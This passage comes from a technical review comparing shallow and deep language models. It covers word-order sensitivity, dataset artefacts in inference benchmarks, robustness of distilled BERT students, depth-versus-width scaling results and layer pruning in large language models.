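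Inference examples can have more places where a change flips the label. In one example from RTE, a small GLUE inference task, the premise reports that Apple executives attacked Steve Jobs, who then resigned, and the hypothesis is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple." Hahn and colleagues found five separate places where a change flips this label, such as replacing Jobs's name in the premise with another person's or "Apple" in the hypothesis with "Google."

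Hahn and colleagues estimated average block sensitivity for 15 tasks, using at least 150 examples for most of them. Sentiment classification on SST-2 and duplicate-question detection on QQP had low values, similar to those of ordinary text classification. The other GLUE classification tasks had substantially higher values, with RTE and MRPC (paraphrase detection) among the highest. They then compared sensitivity with error reduction, the share of mistakes a model avoids relative to always guessing the most common label. The correlation across tasks was −0.71 for averaged word vectors and −0.82 for a BiLSTM, so both tended to do worse on more sensitive tasks. For RoBERTa it was close to zero, at −0.05.

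RoBERTa labelled the altered sentences, so the high sensitivity estimates might have reflected its mistakes. Human annotators relabelled a sample of these sentences, and sensitivity computed from their labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 on SST-2 and 0.91 on RTE.

RoBERTa is deep and pretrained, while the BiLSTM is neither, so the comparison does not isolate depth. Hahn and colleagues credit pretraining, which they suggest builds general-purpose, high-sensitivity operations into the network, so that fine-tuning only has to add a simple classifier. A shallow student can still improve on a high-sensitivity task. On MRPC, a one-layer BiLSTM that learned from BERT's labels on generated sentences closed 68% of its gap to BERT.

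### Shuffling the words

Shuffling a sentence's words tests more directly whether a label depends on their order. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this in *Out of Order* with fine-tuned 12-layer BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models. For each task, they kept only examples that the model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of both labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence per example. Accuracy is therefore 100% before shuffling, and guessing gives 50%.

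| Task | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptability) | 50.7% |
| RTE (inference) | 75.7% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 83.2% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 83.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.0% |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 89.4% |

The models correctly labelled nearly all the shuffled CoLA sentences unacceptable. On the other tasks, they usually gave the same label as they had before the words were shuffled. Pham and colleagues looked for the cues that remained, and estimate that the single most important word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the sentences in SST-2.

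Shared words are an important cue in tasks on sentence pairs. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on QNLI, 15 of the 144 attention heads matched similar words in the question and the answer, regardless of their position. Switching off those 15 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads left it at 97.0%. Three heads, one in each of the first three layers, did 87% of the matching, so this kind of matching may not need a deep network.

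In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues ran a similar test on MNLI, which Pham and colleagues had left out. They shuffled the words of both the premise and the hypothesis 100 times per pair, each time moving every word from its original position.

| Model | Accuracy on normal pairs | Correct labels that survived a shuffle, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (24 layers) | 90.6% | 70.7% |
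| DistilBERT (6 layers) | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 80.0% |

A bag-of-words model would never change its label when the words are shuffled, so the BiLSTM, although it reads words in order, behaves more like one than RoBERTa does. These results also imply that RoBERTa labels about 67% of shuffled pairs correctly and the BiLSTM between 62% and 65%. RoBERTa's lead shrinks from 24 points on normal pairs to between 2 and 5 points on shuffled ones, so most of its advantage on MNLI depends on word order. However, shuffled text is unlike anything in RoBERTa's training, and that alone could lower its score.

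Humans find shuffled pairs much harder. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly even after shuffling, and the experts got 58% and 38% right.

Models learn to ignore word order in training, and different training can correct this. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled sentence pairs without lowering its accuracy on normal MNLI pairs. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) achieved a similar effect by training models to label shuffled inputs as invalid. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to spot sentences with two words swapped, which made it much more sensitive to word order on every task they tried. Its average score rose by 1 point on RTE, fell slightly on SST-2, and rose by less than 0.2 on the other GLUE tasks. Greater sensitivity to word order therefore does little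 to improve scores on these benchmarks.

### Comparing two sentences

Word order matters on MNLI, but so does how a model compares the premise with the hypothesis. The siamese BiLSTM students had to compress each sentence into one vector before comparing them, whereas BERT compares individual words across the two sentences.

A shallow network can do this too, with a cross-sentence attention step that compares each word in the premise with an attention-weighted average of the words in the hypothesis. In the example about the Cardinals, "losing" could be compared directly with "won". *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) describes a classifier based on this step, with small feed-forward networks and no recurrent layer. On SNLI, an older inference dataset about photo captions, a version with 580,000 weights scored 86.8%. A siamese BiLSTM with 2.8 million weights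 scored 84.2%, according to *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016). That paper introduced ESIM, which has one BiLSTM layer before the comparison and another after it, and scored 88.0%.

*Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2017) reports tests of both designs on MNLI. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives a score for the decomposable model. All the models below learned from labeled examples, with no pretraining beyond word vectors.

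| Model | Compares word with word? | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | no | 64.8 |
| BiLSTM | no | 66.9 |
| Three-layer BiLSTM with attention inside each sentence | no | 73.5 |
| Decomposable attention, no recurrent layer | yes | 72.0 |
| ESIM, two BiLSTM layers | yes | 76.8 |

The decomposable model beats the plain siamese BiLSTM by 5 points without any recurrent layer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, cross-sentence attention added 3.3 points with fewer recurrent layers. The size of this gain is uncertain, because other researchers' versions of ESIM scored only 72.3 and 74.1. Implementation differences can evidently matter as much as the design.

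ElFadeel and Peshterliev (2021), in *Decoupled Transformer for Scalable Inference in Open-domain Question Answering*, varied how many layers could compare two sentences while keeping the model's depth fixed. They made the lower layers of ELECTRA, a pretrained 12-layer transformer, read the sentences separately, so that only the upper layers read them together. They then trained each version to copy the original.

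| Layers that read both sentences together | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88.9 | 91.5 |
| 11 | 87.3 | 91.1 |
| 7 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 77.0 | 89.0 |
| 1 | 73.5 | 86.4 |

Three joint layers were almost enough, but with only one, a 12-layer pretrained network scored 73.5 on MNLI, no better than the three-layer siamese BiLSTM. It lost 15.4 points, more than the 13.7 that separate the distilled BiLSTM from BERT-large, possibly because a transformer needs one layer to match the words and another to collect the results at the marker that the classifier reads. But networks that compare the sentences so little can score higher, since a 24-layer BERT in the DSE experiments scored 80.9 while encoding the sentences entirely separately. The score on QQP fell much less, which fits the evidence that many of its labels can be predicted from shared words.

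*DeFormer* (2020) offers a reason why a transformer that answers questions about a passage can process the question and the passage separately in its lower layers. The vectors for the passage hardly depend on the question in those layers, and depend on it much more in the upper ones.

The MNLI gap between the distilled BiLSTM and BERT-large therefore has at least two parts. Encoding the two sentences separately lowers the score by 3 to 5 points in the experiments with shallow networks, and by about 6 points judging from DSE's result. ESIM's best score is still 10 points below BERT-large's, and this remaining gap reflects differences in depth, size and pretraining. Pretraining probably accounts for much of it, since the T5 transformer scored only 68.0 on MNLI without pretraining, below ESIM.

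### Guessing the label from one sentence

Some of a model's MNLI score comes from word cues rather than inference. To build MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the workers' word choices hint at the label. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are common in contradictions, because negating the premise is an easy way to contradict it. Vague words such as "some" and "various" suggest entailment, and reasons introduced by "because" suggest a neutral hypothesis.

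To test how well these clues predict the label, they trained fastText, a classifier that counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of matched MNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would get 35.4% on matched MNLI. They then called the examples that fastText got right "easy" and the others "hard", and tested three models that also see the premise.

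| Model | All of MNLI matched | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN, a more elaborate attention model | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The simplest and most elaborate models are 2.3 points apart on the easy examples and 8.3 points apart on the hard ones, so a score on the full test set makes a simple model look closer to a better one than it is. The distilled BiLSTM's score of 73.0 is probably misleading in the same way, but Tang and colleagues did not report scores on the two subsets.

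Such clues also lower a task's sensitivity. If "nobody" in the hypothesis already points to contradiction, changes elsewhere are less likely to flip the label. Hahn and colleagues expected artefacts to have this effect, so some benchmarks may be easy for shallow models partly because of how people collected the data.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models has not solved the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that simple classifiers could predict the labels of machine-written inference data from the hypothesis alone, and that clues learned from one model's data also worked well on another's. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI.

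### Do compressed students lose more than their teachers?

The HANS test set is built to defeat models that use word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a shortcut. In an invented example in its style, the premise is "The doctor saw the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer saw the doctor". The sentences contain the same words, but the first does not entail the second. A siamese bag-of-words model computes identical vectors for them, so it cannot tell this pair from a sentence paired with itself.

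In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested whether compressing BERT-base makes it rely more on shortcuts. They trained every model on MNLI for the same number of passes.

| Model | Layers | Weights (millions) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| DistilBERT, which copied BERT-base in pretraining | 6 | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 |
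| Six-layer BERT, pretrained without a teacher | 6 | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 |
| BERT-base after pruning 40% of its weights | 12 | 65 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
| BERT-base after pruning 60% of its weights | 12 | 44 | 83.4 | 52.8 |

DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on MNLI and 8.6 on HANS, where its score fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. A compressed model can therefore nearly match its teacher on the benchmark but do much worse on harder inputs. Pruning also lowered HANS scores without removing any layers, so depth is not the only cause. BERT-base itself was weak on HANS, and its score there varies by 15 points between training set-ups, so a drop of a few points is hard to interpret.

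Li, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *How to Select One Among All?*, used a stronger teacher, the 24-layer RoBERTa-large, and compared distilled six-layer students with an identical student trained on labels without the teacher. The student trained on labels scored 83.8 on MNLI and 58.6 on HANS, and the teacher scored 90.2 and 78.2. Their best distillation method, which trains a generator to write inputs on which student and teacher disagree, raised the student's scores to 87.2 and 68.6. In this study, distillation closed about half of the gap to the teacher on both the ordinary inputs in MNLI and the hard ones in HANS.

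The choice of transfer set matters here, as it did for CoLA. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) added 4,695 sentence pairs that target word overlap. The six-layer student's HANS score rose from 61.8 with ordinary distillation to 65.1, with no loss on MNLI. Distilling on only the targeted pairs in the last stage raised the HANS score to 68.3 but lowered the MNLI score to 81.6.

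Deliberate attacks can do far more damage. In *RoSearch* (2021), an algorithm altered the inputs to fool each model, and the accuracy of BERT's distilled students fell from about 90% to between 6% and 7%. BERT was also vulnerable, but less so than its students.

None of these students has fewer than six layers, so the results bear only indirectly on a one-layer BiLSTM.

### Simple classifiers against large models

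Bag-of-words models still compete with much larger models on some tasks. The usual modern version is TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF counts the words or short word sequences in a text and gives less weight to those common across texts. Logistic regression then multiplies each weighted count by a learned score and adds up the results. This classifier can't compute parity, but it is quick to train.

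*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compared TF-IDF classifiers with Laya, a fine-tuned neural encoder, on 1,008 items from six tasks. The TF-IDF classifiers got 89.9% right and Laya got 84.2%. However, each TF-IDF classifier trained on examples from its own task, while Laya trained on a mixed set of 2,818 examples that included none from one of the tasks. The result shows how much a simple model gains from the right training data, but it is weak evidence about which architecture is more capable.

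In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), a combination of three standard classifiers using TF-IDF features scored high on every measure and beat averaged word vectors. Two large language models, Llama-2 and Mistral, each came first on one dataset, but Gemma did worse than BERT despite being larger.

A third approach combines a deep model with a simple one. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a large language model reads each text and fills in a checklist of features, and logistic regression predicts the label from the answers. This is close to Hahn and colleagues' account of fine-tuning, in which a deep model handles the high-sensitivity part of the task and a simple one adds up the results.

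On topic and sentiment, few researchers now dispute that a shallow model can come close to a deep one, given enough suitable text. The open cases are the tasks where order or comparison matters:

- **CoLA.** Its labels clearly depend on word order, which rules out a bag of words but not a recurrent layer. How high a large one-layer BiLSTM could score is still unknown.
- **MNLI.** The plain distilled BiLSTM lacked cross-sentence attention, and ESIM lacked a teacher. Liu's LSTM with attention is the nearest thing to a shallow model with both, but it does not settle how much of the remaining gap is due to depth.
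- **QQP.** The distilled BiLSTM came within 1.2 points of BERT-large, but that may show only that the benchmark is easy. On PAWS, a set of question pairs with many shared words, BERT-base scored 34.7% in Du and colleagues' tests, and RoBERTa-large scored 43.3% in those of Li and colleagues. Both are below the 50% that guessing would give.

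## Shallow language models trained without a teacher

Much of BERT's lead on grammar and inference comes from pretraining, and the distilled BiLSTMs did not get most of it. A fairer test of depth is to train a shallow network and a deep one of the same size on the same raw text and compare how well they predict it. The experiments in this section train networks to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), as large language models are trained to do.

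The usual score is perplexity. If a model gives the n tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_n, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, the same as if it were guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. Many papers instead report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Raising the loss by 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

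### One state vector, updated at every token

In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) built the Grounded Prediction Network (GPN) to find out how well a single recurrent layer can model language. The GPN has one block, one state vector of 2,496 numbers and one memory, and it reuses all three at every token, whereas a 12-layer transformer sends each token through 12 blocks with different weights. Like a one-layer LSTM, the GPN is shallow in layers, and its only depth comes from applying the same layer to one token after another.

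The network takes four steps for each token, where s is the state from the previous token and x is the new token's embedding.

1. Combine the old state with the new token: g = G₁·s + W·x. The gate G₁ works like an LSTM's forget gate.
2. Update the memory M, using g and the corresponding vector from the previous token.
3. Compute the next state: s′ = G₂·g + F(g) + R(g, M). G₂ is another gate, F is a feed-forward network, and R is what the memory returns when the network looks up g.
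4. Turn s′ into probabilities for the next token with one linear layer and a softmax. Then s′ serves as s for the following token.

The memory is a lookup table spread over 15 heads, each a matrix of 128 by 256 numbers, or about 492,000 numbers in all. At each token, the network computes a key k, a value v, a write strength β between 0 and 1 and a decay factor α between 0 and 1, and changes each matrix to

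α·M + β·k ⊗ (v − Mk)

Mk is what the memory returns for the key k, and the symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. So the rule stores only the difference between the new value and the old answer. For example, if β is 0.5 and nothing decays, a memory that returns 2 for a key will return 2 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 3.5 after an update with the new value 5. Adding the full value each time, as simpler rules do, would let old entries accumulate.

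The key comes from the previous token's g and the value from the current token's, so the memory records which state followed which. Suppose a text introduces a character with the invented name "Zorin Pelk". At "Pelk", the network stores the state for "Pelk" under a key made at "Zorin". When "Zorin" appears again, a lookup can return something close to the state for "Pelk". This is the induction task, which a small single attention layer cannot solve. A recurrent layer has an advantage here because it still has the previous state when it writes to the memory. Wang did not test the network on this task.

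### How close one layer came

Wang trained the GPN on web pages with educational content and compared it with two deep models that also had 130 million weights. One was a transformer with 12 layers, and the other was Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model whose 10 layers each have a memory with the same kind of update rule. The last two columns come from LAMBADA, a set of passages whose final word people can usually guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

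| Model | Layers | Perplexity, web text | Accuracy, LAMBADA | Perplexity, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 10 | 15.34 | 0.208 | 17.23 |
| Transformer | 12 | 16.05 | 0.223 | 18.99 |
| GPN with memory | 2 | 16.95 | 0.160 | 27.39 |
| GPN with memory | 1 | 18.06 | 0.146 | 33.45 |
| GPN without memory | 1 | 23.51 | 0.015 | 263.6 |

On web text, the one-layer GPN's perplexity was 13% above the transformer's and 18% above Gated DeltaNet's. A second layer cut those gaps to 6% and 11%. Most of the one-layer result depends on the memory, since a version without it had a perplexity of 23.51 despite a wider state vector of 3,184 numbers.

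Although the two models are equal in size, the GPN has fewer weights left for computation outside its output layer. That layer maps 2,496 numbers to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and has about 80 million weights, more than half the GPN's total. At the transformer's width of 768, the same layer has about 25 million. The shallow model might compare better with the transformer at a larger size, where the vocabulary would take up a smaller share of the weights, but deep models also gain from size, and Wang tested only one size.

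Wang trained each model once, so the table doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. Wang did not include one-layer versions of Gated DeltaNet or of Mamba, another recurrent design, so it is unclear whether the GPN's particular structure matters or whether any wide recurrent layer with a good memory would do as well. The two-layer GPN was also at a disadvantage in training, because its error signals reached back only 512 tokens, against 2,048 for the one-layer version. The amount of training is also uncertain, because the stated batch size, text length and number of steps come to 2.6 billion tokens, but the paper elsewhere gives about 20 billion.

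The GPN is also slow to train because it must process text one token at a time. It learned without the kind of teacher that helped the BiLSTMs, so the design may be able to reach a perplexity below 18.06.

### What the average hides

The one-layer GPN trails the transformer by much more on LAMBADA than on web text. Its perplexity on the final words of the LAMBADA passages was 76% above the transformer's, compared with 13% on web text. It got the first piece of the final word right in 14.6% of the 5,153 passages, and the transformer did so in 22.3%.

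Perplexity on ordinary text averages over every token, and the last few words nearly determine most tokens. Any decent model will predict "hand" after "on the other", for example. Suppose a shallow model does as well as a deep one on 95% of tokens but has ten times its perplexity on the other 5%, which depend on distant context. The shallow model's overall perplexity is then higher by a factor of 10^0.05, or about 12%. A 12% gap could therefore mean that the shallow model is slightly worse on every token or much worse on one token in twenty. Wang attributes the LAMBADA result to the small amount of computation the model does per token, and the result does suggest that the shallow model's errors are concentrated on tokens that depend on distant context.

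Measurements of what the trained network retains give some idea of why. After subtracting the part of the state that is the same at every token, Wang found that the state keeps its content for tens of tokens but has lost nearly all of it after 256. The memory lasts longer. Nine of its 15 heads take between 5 and 322 tokens to fade to about a third of their strength, while the other six take one to three. The design doesn't divide the heads into fast and slow ones, so the split arose in training. The slowest heads could carry a detail across a whole LAMBADA passage, but testing whether the network uses them that way would require switching them off.

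Perplexity and accuracy can also rank models differently. In the table, Gated DeltaNet has a lower LAMBADA perplexity than the transformer but also a lower accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model can lower its perplexity by adjusting its confidence, without getting more answers right. In an invented example with two questions, one model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. It gets one question right and has a perplexity of 4.7. Another model gives each right answer 0.4 and a wrong answer 0.5. It gets neither question right but has a perplexity of 2.5.

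### One attention layer on ordinary text

A one-layer transformer does much worse than the GPN, judging by an earlier experiment at nearly the same size. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) compares transformers of different depths within families that have the same number of weights, using wider feed-forward networks to make up for missing layers. In the family with 134 million weights, the usual 12-layer model has 3,072 feed-forward units per layer, and by the paper's formula the one-layer model has about 54,000.

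| Weights (millions) | Best number of layers | One layer's perplexity, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 5 | 1.59 |
| 134 | 12 | 1.86 |
| 374 | 24 | 1.99 |

One attention layer was 86% worse than the best model of its size, while the GPN was 13% to 18% worse than its deep rivals. The two experiments used different text, and Petty and colleagues trained for much longer, on about 131 billion tokens. They also kept the width of the attention layer fixed, so their one-layer model could not use its extra weights to carry more information between positions. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by the set-up alone. It is also consistent with how the layers work, since an attention layer compares words once, whereas the GPN's layer works on the results of its own earlier steps.

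In all three families, adding a second layer helped by far the most, which fits the theorems that separate one attention layer from two. Going from two layers to four helped much less.

Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on tasks that require familiar pieces in new combinations, such as translating "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula after training in which "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject or only as an object. Deeper models did better, though accuracy on three of the four tasks stopped rising after two to six layers. To check whether this advantage came only from better language modelling, they stopped pretraining the deeper models when their perplexity equalled a shallower model's. The deeper models still generalised better, up to about six layers, so depth helped in a way that perplexity did not measure. Even the deepest models failed on sentences whose structure,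 and not just vocabulary, was new.

### What a one-layer model can write

It is hard to tell from a model's perplexity what its text looks like. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, trained small transformers on short stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would know. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the small transformers depended indirectly on deep networks, as did a BiLSTM trained on GPT-2's sentences. But the small transformers learned from the text alone and were not trained to match another model's probabilities.

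A one-layer model with 21 million weights wrote several paragraphs of mostly grammatical English. It was given a story in which a dog wrecks two children's snowman. In its continuation, the mother comes out, comforts the children and explains that the dog only wanted to play. The children then apologise to the dog and to the snowman. The tone is right and the characters stay the same, but the events make little sense.

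Short prompts show more exactly where the one-layer model fails. When a prompt stops just before saying where a tired Alice goes, the model continues "to bed with a big smile on her face". When Lily's mother refuses her a dog and she asks for something else instead, the model has her ask "her mom again", whereas a four-layer model has her ask her father for a cat. When a girl named Jane asks Alice and Jack for their names, the one-layer model has Jack reply "I'm Jane." This last error seems to come from skip-trigrams. An attention head can find a name earlier in the text and copy it after "I'm", but one layer has trouble also identifying whose name it is.

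Eldan and Li asked GPT-4 to grade the models' stories out of 10. The number of weights in a transformer layer grows with the square of its width, so, excluding word embeddings, four layers of width 512 have about as many weights as one layer of width 1,024.

| Model | Loss | Grammar | Consistency with the story so far | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 1,024 | 1.49 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.09 |
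| 2 layers, width 1,024 | 1.27 | 8.22 | 8.52 | 8.04 |
| 4 layers, width 512 | 1.27 | 8.35 | 8.50 | 8.34 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million weights | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | – |

The one-layer model scores 0.6 points lower than a four-layer model of about the same size on grammar, and 2.3 points lower on following instructions to include a particular word, sentence or plot. It beats the far larger GPT-2 on both measures for which there are grades, but GPT-2 was trained on general web text rather than stories like these. GPT-4 is a fallible grader, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points aren't meaningful, but the gap on instructions is much too large to be grading error.

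In the same experiments, width and depth helped with different things. The one-layer model completed some factual prompts correctly but none of the prompts that required it to keep track of the context. Models of width 64 with more layers failed every factual prompt but sometimes kept track of which character was which.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed number of weights, a network can have more layers or wider ones. The most complete study of this tradeoff that includes one-layer models is *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026). They trained transformers of 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million weights, to predict text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. The table gives the loss per byte on test data, with the best depth chosen on separate validation data.

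| Weights (millions) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.993 | 1.988 | 1.974 | 1.974 (6 layers) |
| 3 | 1.465 | 1.445 | 1.357 | 1.341 (10 layers) |
| 10 | 1.359 | 1.263 | 1.191 | 1.160 (20 layers) |
| 50 | 1.266 | 1.087 | 1.031 | 0.984 (40 layers) |

At the smallest size, one layer is almost as good as any other depth and beats every model with eight or more layers. Those deeper models have to be so narrow (32 numbers per position at 24 layers, against 128 at one) that the extra layers can add little. The gap between one layer and the best depth grows steadily with size, reaching 0.28 at 50 million weights, where adding a second layer closes nearly two thirds of it.

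Extra weights are a poor substitute for missing layers here. The one-layer model, with 50 million weights and ten times as much training text, still did slightly worse than an eight-layer model with 5 million weights, which scored 1.260. Reading bytes probably makes the task harder for a single layer, which must combine letters into words as well as relate the words to each other.

Sun and colleagues fitted a formula to the results: the best depth for P million weights is about 5.3 × P^0.46. That gives 5 layers at 1 million weights and 32 at 50 million. The best width also grows, but more slowly, as P^0.27. They warn that the formula describes one training recipe on one source of text, with no separate tuning for each depth, and that deeper models can take more computing resources to run than shallower ones with the same number of weights.

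Other recent studies also find that moderate depth helps, but the shallowest models they test have well over one layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two models of about 1 billion weights each and found that one with 36 layers consistently beat a wider one with 9. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) reports that deepening a 12-layer transformer of width 768 to 18 layers lowered the loss more per added weight than widening it to 1,152, but cautions that this is not a general rule.

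Transformers of moderate depth differ little in loss. In *The Recurrent Transformer*, Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-weight transformers with 6, 12 and 24 layers and got losses of 2.917, 2.896 and 2.892. The six-layer model's perplexity was only 2.5% higher than the 24-layer model's.

Their own design, the recurrent transformer, makes shallow models even more competitive. In an ordinary transformer layer, each position uses the layer's inputs at earlier positions. In a recurrent transformer, it uses the layer's outputs at those positions, so information can pass through one layer many times. A recurrent transformer with 6 layers (2.860) did slightly better than one with 12 (2.867), and both beat the ordinary 24-layer model. Oncescu and colleagues compared single layers only on artificial tasks such as copying a sequence, where one ordinary layer achieved almost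 nothing and one recurrent layer did well on most tasks. Together with the GPN's results, this suggests that some of the apparent need for more layers is a need for more steps of computation, which recurrence along the text can also supply.

### *The Depth Delusion*

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim in favour of width. It argues that beyond a critical depth, extra layers make a transformer worse, and that well-known models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers, are about four times too deep. The evidence comes from 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers and up to about 7 billion weights.

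Among the models with about 1 billion weights, the loss was lowest at 24 layers (2.821), slightly higher at 12 (2.847) and clearly higher at 80 (2.978). But Fahim and Karim trained each model only once and used the same learning rate for every shape, although very deep networks often need different settings. The higher loss at 80 layers may therefore be due to the training settings rather than the depth itself. The comparison at 7 billion weights is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives the 64-layer model 6.38 billion weights in one place and 7.08 billion in another, so it is unclear whether that model was smaller or larger than the 32-layer one.

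Fahim and Karim's theory does not hold up. They conclude that the best width grows faster than the best depth, with exponents of 0.34 for width and 0.12 for depth in the amount of computation. They derive this by minimising a formula in which depth D and width W appear only in the product D·W². The formula gives the same value for every shape with the same product, so minimising it cannot determine the best depth and width separately. Putting their constants into their final expressions also gives 0.28 for both exponents.

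The claim about GPT-3 rests on a rule that sets the critical depth at 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width W, which gives 23 layers for GPT-3. The paper's best model with 3 billion weights has 40 layers, but the rule would allow it only 19. The paper also reports that a power law, 2.06·W^0.44, fits its gradient measurements far better than a logarithm. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, that law gives about 130 layers, more than GPT-3 has.

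The paper also doesn't support the case for a very shallow model, since it includes no one-layer transformer and its two-layer ones did badly. A two-layer model with 212 million weights had a loss of 3.558, compared with 3.406 for an eight-layer model of nearly the same size and 3.435 for a 16-layer model half as large.

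## How much depth trained deep models use, and what reusing one layer achieves

The deep language models in the last section predicted text better than shallow ones of the same size, but they may not need every layer. If a trained 12-layer network does most of its useful computation in three layers, a shallow network has much less to reproduce. Researchers have studied this by removing layers from trained models and measuring how much each layer depends on the ones before it.

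### Removing layers from BERT

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, removed two, four or six layers from three pretrained 12-layer models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and then fine-tuned the smaller models on each GLUE task. When they removed four or six layers, performance fell least if the layers came from the top and most if they came from the bottom. The table gives validation accuracy with all 12 layers and with only the lowest six.

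| Model | Layers kept | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 84.0 |
| BERT | 6 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 92.2 | 90.5 | 86.4 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| XLNet | 12 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 6 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 83.5 |

On QQP, models scored nearly as well without their upper layers. XLNet stayed within 1 point of its full score with only three layers left, and RoBERTa within 3 points with two. MNLI requires more layers, since BERT could lose only three before its score fell by more than a point. The distilled BiLSTM showed the same pattern. Sajjad and colleagues left out CoLA because its scores varied too much between fine-tuning runs, so they have no result for the task on which shallow models did worst.

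The six-layer BERT scored 81.1 on MNLI. Devlin and colleagues' BERT, pretrained with six layers from the start, scored 81.9, and the six-layer DistilBERT scored 81.8 in Sajjad and colleagues' tests. The upper six layers therefore add about 2 or 3 points on this task, regardless of how the six-layer model was made.

### Removing layers from large language models

A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after the last layer is the word embedding plus all the layers' outputs. Deleting a layer removes its output from this sum and changes the input to the layers above. If the layer's output was small, neither change should matter much.

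Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to delete. They deleted the block of neighbouring layers that changed the direction of the vector least, then trained the model a little more on ordinary text to repair the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the Llama-2 models kept nearly their full accuracy until 45% to 55% of their layers were gone. Accuracy then dropped suddenly to 25%, the score for guessing. The drop came when about 35% of the layers were gone in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

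Reasoning tests were more sensitive to pruning, and any amount lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. According to *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), in Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems depend on a wider range of layers than HellaSwag does.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried harder to repair the damage. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the full model, a form of distillation. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification tests, but only 63% on tests that require a written solution. They then trained the pruned models on the full model's answers to GSM8K's own training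 questions, the most favourable training they could give them.

| Model | Full model, GSM8K | After removing 25% of layers | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | – | 11.3 |

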